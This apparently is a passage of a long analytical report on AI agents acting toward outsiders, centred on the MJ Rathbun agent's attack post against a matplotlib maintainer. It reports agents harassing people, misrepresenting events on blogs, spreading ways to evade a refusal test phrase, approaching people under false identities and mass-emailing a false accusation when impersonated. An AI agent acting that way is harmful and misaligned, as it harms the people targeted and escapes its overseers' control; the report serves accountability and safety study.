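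At least one reference site has gotten the affair wrong, though not in the way Shambaugh feared. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, an entry on the agent's apology, describes the apology as a person's blog post about coming to terms with the library's design. The entry rates it 5 out of 100 for importance and says it has no relevance to AI safety. Someone, or more likely some program, seems to have guessed the contents from the title. The entry doesn't harm Shambaugh, but anyone relying on it would not learn that the attack had happened.

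In the third post of the series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says he spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his first response, so that he could publish his version before the agent's version spread. He eventually wrote four posts about the attack and spoke to several reporters. He thinks he was unusually well prepared. He knew how OpenClaw worked, so he could tell that the author was not an obsessive person who might come after him. He had also removed his personal details from data brokers' websites and frozen his credit reports. Someone without that knowledge or a free day would have found it much harder to respond.

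### The fabricated quotations in Ars Technica

On 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Nobody from Ars had contacted him.

Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made them up because his blog blocks AI systems from reading it. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, gave a different explanation. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, he had first used an experimental tool built on Claude Code to extract exact quotes, but it refused because Shambaugh's post described harassment. Edwards, who was working from bed with a fever, pasted the text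 into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and failed to check it against the original.

Malik's own article ends with a smaller alteration of this kind. Malik quotes Shambaugh as calling the potential of AI agents "enormous", but Shambaugh wrote that there was "quite a lot of potential". The unexplained change is a reason to treat the other details in the article, including the times, with some caution.

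Shambaugh pointed out the false quotations publicly, and Ars withdrew the article. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, reported that this happened the same Friday, while TheWrap dates it two days later. In a message that a reader copied into the comments on Shambaugh's blog, an Ars staff member announced the withdrawal and mentioned that it was Friday afternoon, which supports the earlier date. On Sunday 15 February, the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note calling the episode "a serious failure of our standards". He apologised to readers and said Ars had also apologised to Shambaugh.

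Some people took the retraction to mean that the story of the agent's attack was false, so Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

Edwards took full responsibility and said his co-author had no part in the error. Ars then dismissed him, Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, for the news site Futurism. Ars announced on 27 February that it had completed its review and taken "the appropriate internal steps", but declined to discuss personnel. By the next day, Ars was describing Edwards in the past tense on its website.

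Shambaugh saw the site's response as an example of accountability working. Readers left more than 1,300 comments on the editor's statement, and they knew who was to blame and what standard he had broken. The editor could correct the record and apologise for the organisation, but the agent had no known owner who could do either.

MJ Rathbun apologised sooner than Ars did. But nobody took responsibility for its promise to read project policies, and no one outside could hold it to that promise. Shambaugh's contrast is perhaps a little generous to Ars, which acted only after he had found the false quotations himself. Still, he knew where to complain about them, whereas to reach the agent's operator he had to publish an appeal and wait for a reply. Willison later added a note to his post saying that the operator had contacted Shambaugh, still anonymously.

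## Did the agent act alone? The evidence on authorship

MJ Rathbun's operator has published no logs, so outsiders can't trace the steps that led the agent to the attack post, the way Willison traced the steps that led Claude Opus 4.5 to email Rob Pike. The public evidence is fairly good on whether a language model wrote the post, but much weaker on whether a person told it to. People arguing about the case often treat evidence that a model wrote the post as evidence that nobody asked it to.

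In his first post, the day after the attack, Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to do this. He reasoned that part of OpenClaw's appeal is that people can start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done. That describes how some people use the software, but it is weak evidence about this operator. It also fits poorly with what Shapira and colleagues found in their laboratory, where agents mostly asked their operators what to do.

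### The traces on GitHub

Shambaugh asked his readers for forensic help, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh used the method to collect and publish a fuller record. The record shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The pull request, the attack post and the apology all came during that period, with the attack post eight hours in.

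Nobody could keep up 59 hours of activity at regular intervals by hand, but OpenClaw's scheduled tasks would produce that pattern, so a program was almost certainly running the account. Shambaugh makes a stronger claim, that the pattern is good evidence the agent was acting autonomously at the time. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any time in those 59 hours, and an instruction sent in a private chat would not appear in GitHub's data.

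He also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have shown when the operator slept. It didn't help, because the agent was often responding to other people, and he thinks the plot mostly reflected the waking hours of GitHub users in the United States.

Shambaugh argues in his fourth post that the agent researched him and published several posts of about 1,000 words too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. The argument is less convincing for the attack post alone. By Malik's timeline, the agent linked to the attack about five hours after the pull request was closed. A person could have written the 1,100-word post in that time, or taken a few seconds to ask an agent for it.

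The style of the writing is better evidence. The agent's posts are full of em-dashes, bold text, headed lists and short lead-in questions, and their tone is equally grave on every point. The statement that the operator later published on the same blog rambles and has spelling mistakes. Shambaugh also points out that the statement uses curly apostrophes, which word processors insert automatically, while the agent's posts use straight ones. He infers that somebody wrote the statement in a word processor and copied it over. His inference seems right, and it suggests that the blog likely had two writers, one of them a person. It doesn't show whether that person had asked for the agent's posts.

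### The operator's account

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique key to one of its accounts. Publishing a statement on the agent's own blog is similar evidence, since it shows that the writer controlled the blog, but not that the statement is true.

According to Shambaugh, who reproduces much of the statement, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and ran on a sandboxed virtual machine (a simulated computer closed off from the operator's personal data). The operator switched it between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. This also makes it harder to answer Shambaugh's question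 about which model was behind the attack.

The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions of its account and responding to issues. It also had instructions to build a website and blog frequently about its work. The operator wanted to read the blog instead of getting messages, so the operator's main way of checking on the agent was to read what it had already published.

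The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. Examples include "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. One sentence of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the clauses on either side are denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". When the agent later reported that its comment on the pull request was getting negative feedback, the operator says they replied only "you should act more professional".

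If this account is accurate, the agent acted alone only in the sense that nobody told it to attack Shambaugh. Its standing instructions to watch for replies, answer them without asking and blog about its dealings with other programmers covered almost every step that led to the post. The agent's own contribution was to make the post an attack on a person. That fits Shapira and colleagues' finding about unprompted goals better than the phrase "on its own" suggests.

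The agent's account differs slightly from the operator's. In a GitHub thread about its website, the agent wrote that after the matplotlib incident it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". The operator remembers only the remark about acting more professionally. Either the operator said more than they admitted in their statement, or the agent made up some of the guidance. The second is quite possible, because the agent also claimed in the comment that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight, but he later listed the agent's claim about the timing as evidence that nobody had directed the attack.

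The operator's statement includes admissions that someone inventing a flattering story would probably leave out, such as "you respond, dont ask me". These are only weak evidence that it is honest, because someone who had ordered the harassment of a stranger would look much better confessing to poor supervision. The operator also did not explain why the agent kept running for those six days, and Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted.

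### What was in SOUL.md

The operator published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. The agent published a copy too, in a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". The copies match, except that the agent's lacks the last several lines.

Much of the file is a sharper version of OpenClaw's default, parts of which Shambaugh had quoted before the operator appeared:

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
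|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions", with an order to stop hedging |
| Independence | "be resourceful before asking" | "Always figure it out first", and ask only when stuck |

Two other lines deal with conflict. "Don't stand down" tells the agent that if it's right, it's right, and that it shouldn't let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. "Champion Free Speech" tells it always to support the "USA 1st ammendment". A model that receives these lines along with a notice that a maintainer has closed its pull request can readily conclude that it is right, that someone is bullying it, and that it has a duty to speak out.

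The file also has lines that discourage such an attack. Its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole", and another line includes "Charm over cruelty". The agent broke both, so the file explains the attack less completely than a selective reading suggests. The agent may have broken them because the rule against bad behaviour is vague, while the instructions to push back and commit to an opinion are specific.

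The file contains no instruction to ask before publishing. If MJ Rathbun still had the "Ask first" rule from OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md, the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would have weakened it considerably.

Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusals its developer trained into it. For contrast, he reproduces a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 2 that combines made-up commands, odd dividers and a demand for answers in a "rebel" mode. MJ Rathbun's file has none of these. The blogger Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, calls it "a very tame configuration" but suspects that the lines about being a god and about free speech triggered the agent's behavior.

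A jailbreak was probably unnecessary because no single step looked like a harmful request that a model would refuse. The agent looked up a programmer's public contributions, compared two benchmarks, wrote a blog post about a rejected pull request and uploaded it. These are all normal tasks for a coding agent with a blog, and the harm came from what the agent put in the post. Shambaugh had argued that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked for it on their websites. A reader of his blog who signs as "ag" answered that nobody would ask for a manipulative hit piece in those words. They would ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, and would probably get one. This is a good objection, and it means the lack of a jailbreak is no evidence about whether a person ordered the post.

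### Who wrote the combative lines

Even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator may have written a file that made one likely. Or the file may have become combative through the agent's own edits. OpenClaw's default file invites such edits, and Shambaugh had described how they could go wrong before he saw the real text. An agent that starts as a helpful coding specialist might read a rejection as an attack on its identity, and an indignant post is a "resourceful, opinionated" reply. Over many sessions, small edits could change the agent's personality in ways nobody chose, a process he calls a random walk.

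Some lines look like the operator wrote them. "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelt "ammendment" contain errors that people make but current language models rarely do. The file also includes an instruction for the agent to tell the user whenever it changes the file, so the operator should have heard about any edits if the agent obeyed and the operator read its messages.

Many other lines read like machine writing, but that is weak evidence that the agent edited the file itself. An operator can ask a model to rewrite the file, as OpenClaw's personality guide now suggests, and get sharp, polished lines in one go. The operator's account also favours drift. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or changed, and says the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on and absorbed material there.

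In the copy of the file on Shambaugh's blog, the apostrophes are straight everywhere except in the line that begins "Don't stand down", where all four are curly, like those in the operator's statement. That line probably came from a different source than the lines around it, and the operator's word processor is an obvious candidate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because some language models also produce curly apostrophes, the operator used several models, and copying text between programs can change its punctuation.

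The operator published the file about a week after the attack, and the agent could have edited it in between. One reader pointed out that nobody has compared a version from before the attack with one from after it.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh set out three explanations and put a probability on each:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it | 75% | Continuous activity, machine style, the contents of SOUL.md, the operator's denial, no further attacks |
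| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and waited six days to come forward |
| A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand | 5% | No attack of this type had happened before, and many supposed agents on Moltbook were people |

His 75% estimate covers both a combative file written by the operator and one that became combative over time. He didn't split the figure between the two, and thinks the truth lies somewhere in between. He thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several of the lines, the agent added and changed others, and the operator supervised it loosely. In this scenario, the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it after the story spread.

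These odds make an attack without orders almost four times as likely as one with orders. Much of the evidence he lists cannot support that ratio, because it would look the same whether or not the agent had orders. An agent told to write an angry post would also work through the night, use em-dashes and get facts wrong. Those traces are strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand, so 5% seems reasonable for that explanation, or even too high.

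Some of the remaining evidence is also weaker than it looks. To Shambaugh, the attack staying online after the apology is a sign that no operator was present. But the operator admits receiving the agent's reports of negative feedback and answering them, so somebody was present and left the post up. The agent attacked nobody else, which counts against a habitual troll, but we would expect the same from an operator who lost their temper once.

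Two points suggest that nobody ordered the attack. A person seeking attention would have had little reason to expect a post about a nine-line change to matplotlib to go viral. And if the published instructions are genuine, it is unsurprising that the agent attacked without a further order. On balance, it still seems more likely that nobody ordered the attack, but how much more likely depends heavily on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious interest in the answer.

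### The sceptics' case

Before the operator came forward, 404 Media wrote that it was impossible to tell from the available information whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be an AI. Its reporter had written to an email address that seemed to belong to the account and got no answer. *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value and said a mix of generated text and human intervention was likely. Pixel Envy also wrote that the agent had deleted the attack post, which contradicts Shambaugh's account.

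The skeptics' best argument is that such stories often turn out to be false. OpenClaw was at the height of its publicity, and 404 Media had found people on Moltbook passing off a great deal of their own activity as impressive AI behaviour. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity there. It is unclear whether that figure includes people who told an agent what to post, which is the possibility at issue here. In such a setting, a sensible first guess is that a person was behind any startling thing an agent appears to do.

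In a comment on Shambaugh's fourth post, a reader named Évelyne suggested why the operator might have directed the attack. She thought its tone was too different from the rest of the agent's blog, and suggested that the operator was playing the agent as a character. Someone who identifies with a character would feel hurt when a maintainer rejects it for being an AI, and could retaliate through it with a single prompt. This explains the all-night activity and the machine style equally well as Shambaugh's preferred explanation. The argument from tone is weaker, because a model with "Don't stand down" in its prompt might well change tone on its own after such a rejection.

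A profit motive is less plausible. Somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN one to two hours after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News, and its price rose and then collapsed. Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected with the agent created the coin. It came after the publicity, so it could at most explain why an operator kept the agent running.

The apology is also weak evidence of whether the agent acted alone. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* takes it as a sign that somebody was monitoring the agent, while Shambaugh thinks it is inconsistent with trolling. But language models often apologise when people criticise them, and this agent had a comment thread full of criticism.

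The operator's statement makes it less likely that the agent was wholly invented, since the operator would have had to invent its setup and SOUL.md as well. But it does little against the suspicion that a person gave the order. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, wrote that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right, and the operator released only a personality file and a few remembered messages.

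### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be the log of calls to the model between the closing of the pull request and the publication of the attack. It would show whether the agent was acting on a scheduled check of its mentions or on an order from the operator, which model wrote the post, and what SOUL.md contained at the time.

The operator's machine may have held these records, unless a restart had erased OpenClaw's temporary logs. The model providers may also have had copies of the calls they handled. Because the operator switched providers, each would have only part of the agent's history, though a single provider could have the few calls that matter. If a locally run model wrote the post, no provider would have a record of those calls.

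Drift is a separate question, which an edit history of SOUL.md would settle. Shambaugh asked for one while the operator was still silent. Dated versions would show when "Don't stand down" appeared, and the session notes might show who added it. The operator's uncertainty about that line suggests that no such history exists, or that the operator hadn't checked it.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by the time of his fourth post the account was no longer active on GitHub. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record. But that record contains the agent's output and almost nothing about its input. If the operator has deleted the virtual machine, any logs, memory notes and earlier versions of SOUL.md stored only there are gone. In that case, we probably can't establish whether the agent acted alone unless a model provider kept its copies.

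### How much the answer matters

Shambaugh has argued throughout that people care too much about this question. If someone ordered the attack, one person with a hundred agents can harass thousands of people, and if nobody did, software attacked a human who stood in its way. He called the choice between bad actors and badly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported his view under the heading "Human or machine, it doesn't matter". He acknowledged in his fourth post that the exact degree of autonomy interests safety researchers.

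He is mostly right that it makes little difference to the person attacked who wanted the post written. The accusations were the same either way, and answering them took him the same hours. But it made some difference even to him, because he stayed calm partly because he believed that no obsessive person was behind the post. If the operator ordered the attack out of anger, then an obsessive person, or at least someone with a grudge, was behind it.

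Whether the agent acted alone matters a great deal in judging the operator's fault. The law usually treats someone who orders an attack, and so means to cause the harm, differently from someone who sets up a combative agent and stops watching, who is at most careless. The question matters less for the six days after the attack because, by the operator's own account, the agent had reported the negative feedback and the operator left it running with the attack still online.

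The answer also affects which remedy would have worked. If the agent acted without an order, a setting that required the operator to approve each post might have stopped this one. It would not stop an operator who wants the post published. In that case, the model has to refuse to write the post, or a platform has to take it down.

For safety research, the attack is a more surprising result if nobody ordered it, because it would then be evidence that a mildly aggressive personality file and a rejected pull request are enough to make an agent go after a person by name. If someone did order it, it would show only that a model will help with harassment when the request is phrased well. Shambaugh's first post called the case a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild", which is accurate only if nobody ordered the attack.

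The reader "ag" also objected that people who build and run agents benefit from the confusion, because they can present deliberate bad behaviour as an innocent error. No public evidence shows that this operator did so. But an operator who had ordered such an attack could publish the same statement, and without the logs no outsider could tell whether it was true.

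## Other cases, and what a named operator changes

In March 2026, a month after the attack on Shambaugh, another agent used its blog to criticise volunteers who had stopped its work. This time the operator spoke to reporters under his own name, so people could at least ask him what he had told the agent to do.

### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude. It signs its blog as tom-assistant and used the account TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the encyclopedia, gives the fullest account of what happened there. Its author used Claude Opus 4.6 to help analyse the long discussion pages, so the article's details are most reliable where they match the agent's own dated posts.

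According to The Wikipedian, the account started editing in the first week of March, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It wrote several new articles, including one on Long Bets. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the text as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. In *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026), a post dated 7 March, the agent called the warning reasonable. It admitted that it had disclosed being an AI only afterwards and should have done so at the start. It also claimed to check every citation against the databases that register academic papers, and said its errors were smaller ones, such as wrong years.

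An editor then posted the kind of test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue, and the agent went quiet. The administrator Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Wikipedia requires approval before an automated program edits at scale, and the agent hadn't applied. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent defended not applying as a plausible interpretation of the rules.

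The block came between 6 and 12 March, probably near the start of that period, since The Wikipedian describes a gap of several days before the next exchange. Wikipedia's editors adopted their broader rule against AI-written text later, on 20 March. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) wrongly dates that rule to March 2025, which would mean the agent had broken a year-old rule. The agent did break a narrower guideline already in force, which prohibited using AI to generate new articles from scratch, as Reporters' Lab (2026), a journalism research centre at Duke University, explains.

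Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where other editors leave them messages. A few days after the block, Lebleu asked the agent there what it was for. The agent replied at length the next day and named its operator. Another editor posted the test phrase again, but this time it had no effect.

The agent then wrote a complaint about that editor under the heading "Conduct concerns". It alleged that the editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and had harassed it with the test phrase. It also argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private individual, although it had just named him. Because of the block, it couldn't use the noticeboard where editors report misconduct, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing the complaint for it. It soon lost access to the talk page as well.

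In *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026), dated 12 March, the agent gave its own version of events. It called the block "Fair" but complained that editors had asked about its operator and hardly mentioned its edits. The post names two editors and portrays one as hostile. It is much milder than MJ Rathbun's attack, though 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* calls the agent's blog posts angry. The agent did not invent motives for the editors, and it conceded that the most hostile question, about whom it meant by "I", was "not wrong as a question".

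The blog's main fault is that it mentions an administrator taking away the agent's talk page but omits the conduct complaint the agent had posted there just before. A reader who saw only the blog would think Wikipedia had silenced the agent for answering questions.

The agent also posted about the episode on Moltbook, where, according to Malwarebytes, it described ways for other agents to get around the test phrase. *Being Flagged* shows that the agent was already blogging about its treatment by editors when the first warning arrived, although The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK both say that it turned to its blog after Wikipedia cut it off.

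The blog has a rule meant to prevent angry posts. According to its front page, *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), every post waits as a draft for at least 24 to 48 hours. Malwarebytes reports that the agent waited 48 hours before publishing its complaint, though Malwarebytes may have inferred this from the rule. *Being Flagged* describes a warning that arrived "today", so either the agent skipped the wait or the post carries the date of the draft. In either case, the delay does little unless a person reads the draft before it is published.

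### What Bryan Jacobs said

The operator is Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a company that makes AI software for financial modelling. In an interview with 404 Media, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), he said there was "a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and that he had thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about its experience on Wikipedia.

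Gizmodo took that remark as proof that the agent was performing for its owner. That goes a little too far, because Jacobs did not say when he made the suggestion or how he worded it. An operator who says "you could write about this" hasn't asked for criticism of particular editors. The remark still matters, because a reader of *The Interrogation* would otherwise assume that the agent had decided to write it by itself.

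The edits are a clearer case. Malwarebytes reports that Jacobs told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. The agent likewise wrote that he "set a general direction", that it chose the articles, and that he didn't review its edits before they went live. Both accounts of TomWikiAssist come from Jacobs's side, but neither makes him look very good. MJ Rathbun's operator described a similar arrangement, with a broad task and no approval step.

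Jacobs was probably also involved during the dispute. According to The Wikipedian, the editor whom the agent had accused found in the agent's public code history that Jacobs had changed the code between the two uses of the test phrase. That would explain why the phrase worked only once. If the editor was right, Jacobs had noticed that volunteers were trying to stop his agent and had made it harder to stop. In its own account, the agent wrote that the phrase "doesn't affect my responses" and did not mention any intervention by Jacobs.

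Jacobs admitted that he sent the agent to Wikipedia and may have prompted the blog post, but he did not accept that this was a mistake. He called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the test phrase and to the editors' attempts to find out who he was. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes the agent's creator as saying he was "surprised how upset some people got" and was trying to empathise with people who seemed "disoriented and terrified". The quoted remarks include no apology and no offer to help check what the agent had written. The only statement of responsibility came from the agent, which had promised on its user page to verify its own content.

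### What his name changed

The main benefit of knowing the operator was better evidence. MJ Rathbun's operator could deny ordering an attack, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Jacobs had to answer reporters as an executive with a reputation to protect, and he volunteered a detail that weakened the agent's story. An editor could also compare the agent's claims with its public code.

Knowing Jacobs's name did much less to get anything put right. Wikipedia's editors had blocked the agent before they knew who ran it, and Jacobs thought they were wrong. Sage, also a named operator, stopped its agents' emails once Binksmith agreed that it should. Knowing an operator's name lets people complain to them, but the operator still has to accept the complaint, or someone has to be able to compel them to act.

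The way his name came out is also a problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal one another's real identities. The Wikipedian asks who is responsible when an agent does it. An agent can also name the wrong person. Jacobs later confirmed his role, but if the agent had invented a name or picked one from its notes, a stranger would have received the questions meant for its operator, much as Anthropic took the blame for the email to Pike.

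Some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was an agent or a person pretending to be one. One of them replied that it made no difference to how Wikipedia should proceed. That is right for blocking, because editors can remove bad articles and block the account that posted them without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them.

### Kai Gritun's pull requests

The agent Kai Gritun sent mostly useful material and attacked nobody. In the week of the attack on Shambaugh, it emailed Nolan Lawson, who works for the software security company Socket and maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the agent introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", mentioned code that OpenClaw had accepted from it, and asked whether Lawson would like it to "tackle some open issues" in his projects.

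According to some reports, the agent offered him paid work. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, for example, describes the email as an offer of paid consulting, but the quoted text doesn't mention money. Socket looked into the account afterwards and found that the agent did advertise paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw.

Socket also found that the GitHub account was created on 1 February. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories, and 22 projects had accepted 23 of its changes. The agent opened at least about seven pull requests a day over the two weeks before CSO Online's report. Projects that had accepted or were considering its changes included Nx, a widely used development tool, and Cloudflare's kit for building programs that run on the company's network.

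The agent told Lawson it was an AI, but its GitHub profile contained no such disclosure. Some maintainers who knew the agent only from GitHub may have thought they were helping a keen newcomer.

Socket calls this "reputation farming", which means collecting accepted contributions so that people will trust the account later. It warns that an agent could build in far less time the kind of reputation that took the xz-utils attacker years. The comparison is fair about speed but gives little evidence of Kai Gritun's purpose. Socket says that the agent's changes were not malicious and had passed human review, and a person selling OpenClaw services has an ordinary commercial reason to look busy on GitHub. Socket also sells protection against this sort of attack, so it has some interest in making the risk sound large.

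CSO Online does not name an operator. Somebody presumably collects the fees for those services, so a paying customer might be able to find out who it is. A maintainer who only wants the pull requests to stop can't identify the operator that way.

### Sales emails

Other agents have written to strangers to sell things. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a message from "Elif", who had read his blog posts about code review. Elif was promoting a tool that scores pull requests to help maintainers filter out low-effort ones written by AI. When Danjou asked how many customers the tool had, he was told that it had none and that Elif was an AI agent whose operator, "Lee", was a researcher in Arizona.

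Danjou praised the agent's honesty and invited it to write again, which was generous, since he had answered its first email without knowing that it came from a machine. His case is a useful contrast to the angrier ones because he found the exchange better than most sales emails he gets from people.

The developer of DB Pro, a database program, had a more mixed reaction. On 18 August he mentioned on Hacker News that two customers had switched to his product. *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, which he wrote as JayJay, reproduces both emails that followed. One agent, Razzlo, offered him a report on his competitors for $20. The other described itself as marketing chief of a company called Organ and asked whether his 40% discount was making up for poor distribution. Both said in their first message that they were AI agents.

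He gave them credit for that, but didn't think it made the emails welcome. Personal details in a sales email used to show that somebody had spent a few minutes on it, and the time this took limited how many they could send. An agent can write an equally specific email to everyone in the thread. He proposes that an agent should contact only people its owner would have contacted personally, which would restore some of that limit. His proposal is a looser version of Willison's demand for human review.

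The Organ email also claims that agents run the company. If so, a recipient could know which business sent it but not which person to complain to.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out incidents that began as tests. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes one in which an agent in a British government evaluation approached real maintainers under false identities.

| Agent and date | What it sent or published | Did it disclose that it was an AI? | Was the operator known? | Who corrected it, and how soon |
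|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, October to December 2025 | Emails to charities and journalists, many with false claims; later, thank-you emails | Yes, in the email to Pike | Yes, Sage | Binksmith banned unsolicited email the day after the one to Pike, about two months after the first mass emails |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | A post attacking Shambaugh | Yes, on its website | No; the operator came forward after six days but stayed anonymous | The agent apologised the same day, but the attack stayed online |
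| Kai Gritun, February 2026 | 103 pull requests and an email to Lawson | In the email, but not on its GitHub profile | No | No reported correction |
| TomWikiAssist, March 2026 | Wikipedia articles, a complaint about an editor, and blog posts | Only after a warning | Yes, Jacobs, first named by the agent | Editors blocked it within days of the first flag; no reported correction of the blog |
| Elif, undated | A sales email to Danjou | Only in a later reply | Only as "Lee" in Arizona, according to the agent | Danjou didn't ask for any |
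| Razzlo and Organ's agent, August | Sales emails to the developer of DB Pro | Yes, in the first message | Only the names iLands (the service Razzlo works on) and Organ | No reported correction |

Disclosure was common in these cases, but it rarely identified a person. Outsiders could identify only two operators by name, Sage and Jacobs, and only Sage changed its agents' instructions in response to complaints.

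### Why the cases don't give a rate

These cases can't show how often agents bother strangers, because someone has to notice that the sender is an agent, and nearly all of these agents said so themselves. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Lebleu thinks Wikipedia was lucky that TomWikiAssist was open about being an agent, since others have reason to hide it. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, services that make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. It stopped when editors confronted it, and they blocked it without learning who ran it.

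The recipient then has to publish something for the case to become known. Pike, Shambaugh and Danjou all had an audience, and Pike and Shambaugh also had grievances that made good stories. Someone who deletes an odd email from a stranger doesn't report it, and neither does a maintainer who merges a decent change from an account like Kai Gritun's. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent quarrels, underrepresent dull or useful messages, and make up a small fraction of the total.

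Reports of large numbers are weak in a different way, because without the senders' records it is hard to say how much comes from agents acting alone. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that maintainers are receiving a flood of poor security reports and links it to OpenClaw. But a person can paste a chatbot's text into the same form, and the maintainer would see the same bad report.

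Calculating a rate also requires a total to divide by. Shambaugh's estimate of hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations doesn't show how many have an email account or ever write to anyone but their owner. Danjou wondered whether Elif had sent 500 such emails that day, but he had no way to find out. The Hacker News thread that attracted Razzlo and Organ's agent had more than a thousand comments. A small survey asking the commenters what emails they received could at least give a rate for that thread.

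## What tests show about agents and outsiders

Researchers who test an agent write its instructions and keep its logs, so they can usually tell whether a person directed what it did. No outsider has been able to determine this for the attack on Shambaugh. However, tests tend to use unusual conditions, so, like AI Village's logs, they show what agents can do but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

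### A false accusation sent to an agent's contacts

One of the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* resembles the attack on Shambaugh more closely than any other test. Shapira and colleagues gave each of their six OpenClaw agents an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's abstract refers to eleven case studies, while the team's website lists sixteen incidents, including six in which the agents behaved safely.

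The agent in this case was Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to Chris Wendler, one of the authors. By then, the researchers had found a way to impersonate him. A researcher whose requests Ash had refused changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash checked the account's Discord ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. There Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, accepted the researcher as its owner, and deleted its own memory and personality files on request.

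On 19 February 2026, after the official two weeks ended, Shapira used the same method. Posing as Wendler, she told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm Wendler and all Jews. She told it to alert all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the accusation did not name a living person.

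Ash sent the warning to its full mailing list and, according to the paper, "beyond". It also tried to post on Moltbook, but its account there was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several study participants were asking Shapira about the urgent message. The case study identifies no other recipients. According to the label on one published log, more than 52 agents were contacted, presumably by some route other than a public post.

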